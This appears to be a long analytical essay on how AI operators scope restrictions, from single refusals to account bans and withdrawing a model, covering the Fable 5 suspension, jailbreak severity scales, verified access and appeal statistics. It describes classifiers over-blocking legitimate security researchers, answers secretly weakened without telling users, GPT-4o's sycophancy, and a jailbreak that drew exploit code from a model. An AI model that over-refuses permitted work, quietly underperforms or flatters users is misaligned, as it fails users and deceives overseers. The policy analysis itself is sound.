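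How much a ban achieves depends on what an account costs and how long it lasts. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $10 and lasts 30 days, so a group pays 33 cents a day to keep one running. If the operator detects these accounts in three days instead, the group pays $3.33 a day. Making accounts ten times as expensive without changing detection would have the same effect. Either change would deter a casual user sooner than a company that wanted millions of answers.

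Identity checks can raise the price of getting a new account. According to Okta, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such checks also inconvenience honest new users and give criminals more reason to steal accounts that have already passed. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* points out that when this happens, investigators find it much harder to trace misuse to its source. The operator may ban the victim of the theft while the thief switches to another account.

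Bans work better alongside measures that a new account can't undo. After its automated systems detected a malware project called ScopeCreep, OpenAI banned all the associated ChatGPT accounts and worked with the company hosting the code to take it down. The developer could have opened a new account but would have needed somewhere else to distribute the program.

Even an imperfect ban can slow down a long project. If an attack takes 200 turns and each account lasts for 40, the attacker needs five accounts and has to explain the work again four times. Each restart gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. A ban does much less against someone who needed only one dangerous answer and already has it.

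### What studies of social platforms found

Social media companies were removing posts and banning people long before AI companies began restricting accounts, and researchers have measured some of the effects. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's systems acted on comments whose scores passed a threshold, so the researchers compared comments just above the threshold with comments just below it. The two groups were nearly identical, except that Facebook was more likely to have acted on the comments above the threshold.

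Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even by other people. Its author also broke fewer rules afterwards, and this lasted longer than any drop in how much they commented. Hiding comments had no statistically significant effect. A narrow action can therefore change someone's behaviour without driving them away, at least for borderline comments. The method can't measure the effect of moderating the worst comments, because their scores are far from the threshold.

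Account bans can have a much larger effect when the person has an audience. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 49 million tweets around the bans of three people, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Posts that mentioned them fell by roughly 90% on average, and their supporters became somewhat less active and less toxic. Because it covers only three famous people, the study provides little evidence about ordinary accounts.

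Banned users may continue elsewhere. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali, Saeed and colleagues followed people who used Gab, a network with looser rules, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them. These users became more active and more toxic on Gab, although their potential audience was smaller. The study leaves out anyone who gave up after being suspended.

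Bans would probably be less effective for an AI assistant than these findings suggest. Alex Jones can't take his Twitter followers with him to a new account under a false name, but someone who wants help with malware needs no followers and can get the same answers from a new account. The move to Gab is more comparable, because some of the people who had been reverse engineering their devices switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where no operator can see a dangerous request or restrict anything.

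The Facebook result should apply best to people who break a rule carelessly and want to keep using the service. For them, a refusal with a clear explanation may be enough. A ban is a stronger deterrent for people who would lose something they can't easily replace, such as years of saved work or access to a model the company offers only to trusted users.

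## When one user cannot be separated from the others

The narrowest restriction an operator can place on a person depends on which users it can tell apart, however precise its evidence is. Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework helper on OpenAI's models, and 10,000 pupils use it through the company's single account. One pupil starts asking for ransomware. OpenAI may have strong evidence about whoever is typing, but if every request arrives under the company's name alone, it can only refuse individual requests or cut off the whole company.

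### Identifiers for end users

OpenAI lets a business attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that shows which end user sent it. When suspicious traffic to one of OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole business's access to these models if the business sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after warnings and human review. OpenAI can also begin with a milder step for a suspected user, such as holding back a streamed answer until extra checks finish.

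In the tutoring example, suppose each pupil gets 100 useful answers a week. Blocking the company for seven days would deprive the other 9,999 pupils of 999,900 answers. In the earlier example, suspending a suspect who wanted a biological weapon prevented only 300,000 units more harm than refusing his request. Under the break-even rule, blocking the company would therefore not be worthwhile even if OpenAI were certain of his guilt, but blocking his identifier would be worthwhile at a probability of well under 1%. If the harm were ten times as great, blocking the company would become worthwhile at a probability of about one in three.

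Without identifiers, OpenAI can still narrow the restriction by asking the company for help. The company knows who its pupils are and can compare its login records with the times of the flagged requests. A warning before the block gives it a chance to do this. The warning is less useful if the company itself is the problem, like the reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application.

OpenAI depends on the business to issue reliable codes. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the codes are optional, and a business can send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. A block on a session ID may last only until the visitor starts another session. A dishonest business could also issue a new code for every request, so that 50 flags for one person would look like one flag each for 50 people. OpenAI would then have good reason to restrict the whole organisation.

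Some requests pass through another company before they reach the model provider. Vercel runs a gateway that connects developers to models from several providers, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a developer can pass a code for each end user to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If any company along the way fails to forward the code, the provider can no longer distinguish that user from the others.

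### What privacy costs in precision

OpenAI advises businesses to hash a username or email address before sending it. Hashing turns the username or address into a string of characters that OpenAI can't easily convert back. The same input always produces the same string, so OpenAI can connect a pupil's requests over several months without learning the pupil's name.

Hashing email addresses protects privacy only partly. Someone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the business added a secret value before hashing. The conversations may also reveal who the pupil is. A random code for each user, which only the business can match to a name, would let OpenAI restrict one person just as precisely and would resist attempts to identify users from a list of addresses.

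Storing conversations gives the operator more information but exposes more about every user. Some OpenAI customers have zero data retention, which suits firms that handle confidential material. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks on each request to its cybersecurity models. A suspicious request may return an error, sometimes partway through an answer.

OpenAI probably adds the extra checks because it can't return to the conversation later. When it keeps a customer's traffic, it can answer a doubtful request, compare it with others the next day and restrict the user if a pattern appears. Without that record, it has to decide when the request arrives.

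Suppose a firm sends 100 ambiguous requests, one of them harmful. If OpenAI stores the data, it could answer all 100 and find the attacker afterwards, but it would have given one harmful answer. Without stored data, it might block all 100, which would stop the attacker but also deny harmless users 99 answers. Zero retention therefore makes restrictions narrower but probably more frequent.

Customers with zero retention can still lose access for one user or the whole organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold. An operator could count flags without keeping any text, but nobody could then reread the flagged requests to check whether the classifier had made the same mistake 20 times. A security tester who did nothing wrong would therefore have a harder time proving it.

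Operators should ask for identifiers before stored conversations. A random code for each pupil reveals little and is enough to keep one pupil's misconduct from shutting out 9,999 others. Storing everything those pupils write exposes all of them to hackers, court orders and curious staff, and mainly improves decisions about the few whom a classifier flags. Storage is easier to justify for a model, such as Fable 5, that could help with grave harm. Even then, an operator could keep only the flagged exchanges, or let the customer hold the records and submit them if it disputes a restriction.

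### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 set a scope that Anthropic had no way to apply. Three days earlier, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

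On that Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Fortune (2026) added that they applied even to Anthropic's noncitizen employees.

Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, so its reasons are known mostly from officials' remarks to reporters. One official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted because another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears. The official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the administration's harsher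 account, that the company had brought the controls on itself.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An internet address suggests where a person is but not their nationality, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

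The government first allowed access for customers it could approve as a group. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export control means the risk that a product reaches people who aren't allowed to have it.

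### How well the order fitted the flaw

Anyone who could type the prompt could use the technique, whatever their nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal would have kept access while a Canadian Anthropic employee lost it. Nationality matters more if the main fear was foreign governments, but an intelligence service can borrow or steal an American's account.

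The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that there was no mechanism for complying with such an order. It also pointed out that the technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). If they had reviewed it, they might have noticed the problem of checking nationality before the letter went out.

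A two-week delay would have given Anthropic time to check some users' documents or agree on a list of approved organisations. But if the danger was as serious as officials feared, attackers would have had the same two weeks. An order that takes effect immediately limits the operator to the distinctions between users that it can already make.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If the danger was small, the suspension prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used a different model.

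Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and other models matching the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report doesn't prove that the technique couldn't have drawn harder ones out of Fable 5. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, still called the severity contested when it reviewed the dispute in late June. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's complaint that it had received only "verbal evidence" with the administration's description of its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic's account is the stronger of the two because the company has since worked through the report with Amazon and the government, and its list of matching models is specific enough for others to check.

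Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, which is odd because that model could find the same vulnerabilities. On Anthropic's own evidence, the classifier adds little protection against what the Amazon researchers did, though it may stop variants that would use abilities only Fable 5 has.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Suppose it wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of 1,000,000 coding requests a day, and each answer from the weaker model is worth a tenth less, as in the earlier fallback example. Programmers would lose the equivalent of 500 useful answers a day. If all 1,000,000 requests went to the weaker model, which is roughly what the suspension did, they would lose the equivalent of 100,000.

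The narrower fix was far less disruptive, but it took more than two weeks to arrive. In the meantime, Anthropic could have used a cruder fix by sending every risky-looking coding request to Opus 4.8, much as it was already doing with biology. Because the technique looked like an ordinary request to fix code, this would have affected a lot of normal programming. It also wouldn't have satisfied the order, which barred foreign nationals from the models altogether.

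### Rating how severe a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government disagreed without a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Software security has had such a scale for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that companies know which to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a proposal for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

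The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
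- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

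Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been rated severe. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that the same behaviour would now count as no gain, because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

The criteria give a lopsided picture of the June jailbreak.

| Criterion | The June jailbreak |
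|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | Above zero, since the technique exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high for finding flaws, lower for a complete attack |
| Discoverability | High, since asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try |

The first row alone makes the rating CJS-0. If an assessor gave the capability gain even one point, the other three scores would also count, and the total could be much higher. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on one comparison, which Anthropic ran on its own product.

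Adam Gleave leads the safety organisation FAR.AI and tests models for several developers. He says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone how soon to update safeguards. CNAS proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against models from across the industry. Such testing would have settled the main question in June, possibly within days.

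If five companies' models all give attackers the same help, stopping at zero lets each company rate its own jailbreak as CJS-0 because of the other four, even though together they could withdraw the help by fixing all five. A CJS-0 rating is safer when one of the alternatives is a scanner anyone can download or a model with public weights, because no company could withdraw that.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style framework. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Capability gain is still a criterion, so the comparison with weaker models would count in Anthropic's favour under this framework too.

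CNAS's test includes a criterion called depth, which Anthropic's draft lacks. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Because serious attacks take many turns, a technique that fails after the first answer may need only a patch, even if it works on many subjects.

The separate scores can help set the scope of the response, although the severity level doesn't determine it. A large capability gain across many kinds of attack is a reason to restrict more of the product, perhaps a whole subject instead of one technique. High scores for ease and discoverability are a reason to act before a precise fix is ready. CNAS lists the possible responses as patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access.

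### When to restrict everyone

A restriction on all users is right when anyone can exploit the flaw, the harm would be grave, no narrower fix can arrive in time, and the model gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Anyone could exploit the June jailbreak, but on Anthropic's evidence the harm would not have been grave and the model gave attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

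A clearer case would be a one-line prompt on a public forum that made a model write working attacks on power stations, when no other model could produce them. Thousands of people could copy the prompt within an hour, so suspending accounts would be too slow, and a classifier might take two weeks to train. The operator should withdraw the model the same day, give users an older one in the meantime, and restore access for known organisations first. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start on preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't commit to withdrawing the model.

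How much a withdrawal disrupts people depends on what they can use instead and how long they have relied on the model. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers went back to the models they had used the week before. The June suspension was therefore less drastic than the phrase "for everyone" suggests. The same order would have done much more damage a year later if hospitals and software companies had been running their daily work on the model.

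OpenAI faced an easier decision in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later, and then spent about a day restoring the previous version for everyone. The fault was in the model, so OpenAI had no particular user to restrict. It also had a slightly older GPT-4o ready, and users lost almost nothing when it came back.

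## Notice, expiry, appeal and verified access

When an operator wrongly restricts someone's session or account, that person usually has to act to regain normal use, and what works depends on the scope of the restriction. By contrast, users got the older model back automatically when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The operator can make mistakes easier to undo by explaining what it has restricted, setting an end date and reviewing appeals. It can also prevent some mistakes through verified access.

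### Why users need to know the scope

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude was blocking security researchers in the middle of their work. One of them tried to resume several sessions on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and got the same error every time. Claude could reject even a simple follow-up message because of something earlier in the conversation, so rewording the follow-up didn't help. The researchers had to start again in new sessions.

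| What the operator restricted | What usually helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| One response | Narrowing or rewording the request | Starting a new session with the same request |
| The session | Editing the flagged message or starting a new session | Rewording only the latest message |
| The account | Waiting for the restriction to end, appealing or applying for verified access | Starting a new session |
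| All users | Using another model until a fix arrives | Opening a new account |

OpenAI's notice for GPT-5.5 was fairly useful. An example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) tells the user that a classifier flagged the chat for cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing, and links to the verified access programme.

The message that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 is vaguer about scope. It begins "This request requires additional safety checks", although the cause may be the account's recent activity. Someone who asked about a birthday cake could waste time rewording a question that didn't trigger the checks. An older message about "multiple flags" in the user's conversations pointed more clearly to the account, but it also sounded more like an accusation.

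### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it restricted help with frontier model development, meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. If a classifier detected such work, the system would weaken Fable 5's answer without telling the user. The possible methods included changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to a passage of the system card that Willison (2026) quoted. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic instead notified users when it fell back to a weaker model.

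The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the hidden limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. That share is small, but it would fall on very few people. Out of 1,000,000 requests a day, 0.03% is 300. If all 300 came from 50 AI researchers who each sent 20 requests a day, Anthropic would be weakening 300 of their 1,000 answers, or 30%, and they would have reason to doubt the other 70% too.

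The policy angered many AI researchers within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

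Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy, but Howard had objected to the restriction itself. The developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

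There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since attackers learn from visible refusals. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which adds a second reason. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

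But a hidden false positive does much more harm than a visible one. In the earlier example, a harmless user who knowingly got a weaker answer lost 0.1 units. Suppose a programmer trusts a secretly weakened answer, builds on it, and loses the equivalent of five useful answers, or 5 units, looking for the fault. That hidden mistake does as much harm as 50 visible ones. On these numbers, secrecy is better for harmless users only if it reduces false positives more than fiftyfold, and Anthropic gave no figures for the reduction in its explanation.

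Hidden limits also make it harder to know what a model can do. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company's training targets for a model can't guarantee its behaviour if the company alters the model's answers during use. An outside tester who got a poor result from Fable 5 could not have told whether the model was weak at the task or a classifier had intervened.

Secrecy probably works least well against the most capable adversaries. A rival AI company can run the code it receives or compare it with another model's, and will eventually notice that the answers are poor. An operator can tell the user what it has restricted and how to regain access, and still keep most of the benefit of secrecy by withholding which words triggered the classifier and how many flags lead to a suspension. It can also stay silent while it investigates a network of accounts, because monitoring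 alone doesn't give a harmless user a bad answer.

### Fixed and extendable periods

An end date limits the damage from a mistaken restriction even if nobody notices it was a mistake. OpenAI restricts API access over suspected cyber misuse for a fixed seven days, but new flags can extend the extra checks on GPT-5.6 accounts.

This difference matters most to specialists. One of the biologists from the earlier example sends 100 requests a week and gets a false flag on 5% of them. If a restriction begins at the third flag, she reaches it after 60 requests on average, or about four days. If the restriction is a fixed seven-day block, she alternates between about four days with access and seven without, and spends about 63% of her time restricted.

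Now suppose the restriction lets her keep working, but every new flag restarts the seven days. To get out, she has to send 100 requests in a row without a flag. If the flags are independent, the average number of requests she needs is:

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) / (0.05 × 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 3,360

At 100 requests a week, this takes about 34 weeks. Roughly four days later she reaches three flags again, so she is restricted about 98% of the time. Under the same rule, an ordinary user with a false-flag rate of 0.1% would need only about 105 requests, or just over a week, to get the restriction lifted.

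OpenAI's extra checks are much milder than a block, so a long duration is easier to accept. Extending a restriction is also useful because an attacker can wait out a fixed one. A sensible compromise would be to let new flags extend a restriction up to a limit, perhaps 30 days, and then require a human reviewer to renew it. If the reviewer finds that the flags came from ordinary work, further flags for the same kind of work should stop counting.

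### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares this with Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half of 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
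| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in the latest period, to 10.6%. This doesn't establish how many of all the bans were mistaken, because the number of people who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number banned. If Anthropic reversed every mistaken ban and no others, 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were mistaken, or 0.37%. If bans that were never appealed were mistaken as often as those that were, the total was about 1.2 million.

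The true error rate could lie anywhere between these figures or outside them. Someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, which would make the overall error rate lower than the reversal rate. But some mistaken bans are never reversed, because innocent people give up or switch to a competitor, or because reviewers can reject a valid appeal. The totals also include bans for reasons such as registering from an unsupported country, so they don't isolate mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers.

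OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but none for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports complaints from EU users in separate tables. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these tables count warnings as suspensions, so the number of people who lost access may be much lower than the number of suspensions.

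Reversal rates also depend on who reviews the decision. According to the European Commission, online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews social media disputes, had made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, and over three quarters went against the platform (*Transparency Report*, 2025). People probably take their strongest cases to an outside reviewer, so the gap doesn't prove that the platforms' own reviewers were careless. Most of the Centre's cases also concerned posts or accounts, which are easier for an outsider to judge than a long history of private conversations with an assistant.

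A rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had deactivated accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some of them. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply about a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 acknowledged that one user's appeal might have gone through before the broader fix. When an operator discovers a fault like this, it should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault was active. Otherwise, users have to find out about the fault and appeal again.

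Anthropic lets people on its individual plans log in and export their data after it bans them for violating its usage policy, which limits what they lose if the ban was a mistake.

### Rights to reasons and complaint in the EU

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service (one that stores information users provide) must generally give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes their content or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated systems, the legal or contractual grounds, and the ways to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also give the territorial scope and duration of the restriction.

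Article 20 applies to online platforms, which also make users' content public. Most small firms are exempt. Platforms must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They can't leave the outcome entirely to automated systems, and must reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint shows it was wrong.

These rights cover only some AI services. OpenAI's report under the Act includes ChatGPT, its search function, Sora 1 (a video generator), OpenAI's developer forum and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users can share). OpenAI says users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. Neither report lists the company's API, so a developer who loses API access may not be able to rely on these rights.

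Articles 17 and 20 apply most clearly when someone publishes content, such as a GPT in OpenAI's public store. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine doesn't settle whether they also cover private conversations, because they apply to hosting services and platforms rather than to search engines as such. Outside these rules, OpenAI promises less. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons, though anyone who disagrees can appeal.

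Article 17 would still make a good template for notices elsewhere. A user who knows the reason for a restriction, how long it lasts and how to appeal can usually work out what to do next. An AI operator would also have to state whether it restricted the response, the session or the account, because "territorial scope" in the Act refers only to where a decision applies.

### What verified access relaxes

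Verified access can prevent mistakes that an appeal would only correct afterwards. It is meant for dual-use requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. A better classifier can't tell a defender from an attacker if both type the same words, but information about who is asking can help.

When OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a published flaw, the default model refused, while the same model under Trusted Access wrote one for testing a fix. When OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live server, the Trusted Access version also refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised work, carried it out. Under Trusted Access, OpenAI continued to block activities such as stealing credentials and deploying malware.

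OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitoring system's cybersecurity blocks, but the model can still refuse requests. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

In OpenAI's test of requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, Sol completed 1.5% of the requests by default and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Removing the outer blocks under Blue made little difference because nearly all the refusals in this test came from the model's training. Blue may help far more with everyday defensive work, which the test didn't cover. The test also couldn't measure how much of the additional help would go to legitimate users.

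Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

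Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, among other things. The programme relaxes only cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified security tester gets no extra help with biology. This limit is sensible because experience in testing networks is no evidence that someone can work safely with biological viruses.

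The Life Sciences Verification Program is the biology counterpart to Anthropic's cyber programme. Anthropic describes it as giving professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic had enrolled the first life-science participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI admits select institutions that have service agreements with the company to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's reported 60% and 85% reductions in unnecessary interventions came from changes to the general Fable models, so they don't measure the effect of either of its verification programmes.

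Verified access can also be too broad. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, including an accountant who has no use for exploit code. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation can restrict access to chosen workspaces, but if it exceeds the limit on users, all of its workspaces lose access. If a firm at the limit with 75 approved testers added one more by mistake, all 75 would have their work interrupted. Blocking the extra addition would enforce the same limit without interrupting anyone's work.

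### Who gets left out

Independent researchers have fewer options than companies. Anthropic accepts individuals only for Defense Access, so a self-employed tester can't get the tier meant for simulated attacks. A small testing firm that lacks recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the way banks watch for unusual customer behaviour. Offensive security work always looks abnormal by that standard, even when the system's owner has paid for it.

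Some applicants are approved quickly. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. It suggested that early approvals favoured people with public work and ties to a specific organisation. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

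Better evidence won't help every applicant, because Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation operates in, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A competent and honest team may therefore be unable to qualify because of the country it operates in.

Verification can make things worse for people who don't qualify. In the earlier example, 1,763 biologists, 150 ordinary users and 100 attackers reached three flags. Suppose 80% of these biologists verify themselves and five attackers also get through. Among the remaining unverified accounts, about 598, the malicious share rises from 5% to 16%. This helps reviewers find the attackers, but it also makes an honest biologist who can't get verified look about three times as suspicious.

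About 0.35% of verified accounts are malicious. For help with a biological weapon, that is still above the 0.07% at which the break-even rule favoured suspension over refusal. Passing an identity check therefore doesn't justify lifting every biology safeguard, and operators need to keep monitoring verified users.

### Identity checks and stolen credentials

Anthropic requires government-issued photo identification to verify individuals and may ask for a live selfie. These checks make bans harder to evade, but they reduce privacy and don't show what someone intends to do. Anthropic also requires most members to accept data retention, which exposes the confidential code and client records that security testers handle.

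To protect verified accounts from theft, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier on 15 December. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key replaced once a year. Neither measure stops an approved employee from misusing their access.

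Operators can avoid some of this risk by giving people the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the operator still has to make sure customers scan only code they are entitled to test.

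## Measuring whether the scope was right

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone notices and contests. To find out whether a restriction usually has the right scope, an operator must measure collateral loss and leakage directly, including among users who never complain. The classifier's error rate alone is not enough, because the loss also depends on what the operator restricts after each flag.

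### From error rate to collateral loss

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and a user sends 100 harmless requests a week in two sessions of 50.

If the operator withholds only the flagged response, the user loses 0.1% of responses.

If the operator restricts the rest of the session, the user loses the flagged response and every later one. The tenth request, for example, gets an answer only if none of the first ten raised a flag, which has a probability of 0.999¹⁰. Averaging over all 50 requests gives the share lost:

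1 − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999⁵⁰) / 50 ≈ 1 − 48.75 / 50 ≈ 2.5%

The user sends 1,000 requests on average before a flag, which takes ten weeks. If each flag then restricts the account for a week, the user is restricted for one week in 11, or about 9% of the time.

All three cases use the same classifier, but restricting the account causes about 90 times as much loss as withholding one response. For the biologists in the earlier example, whose false-flag rate was 5%, even restricting the session takes away most of the service.

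| What each flag restricts | Loss at a 0.1% false-flag rate | Loss at a 5% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.1% | 5% |
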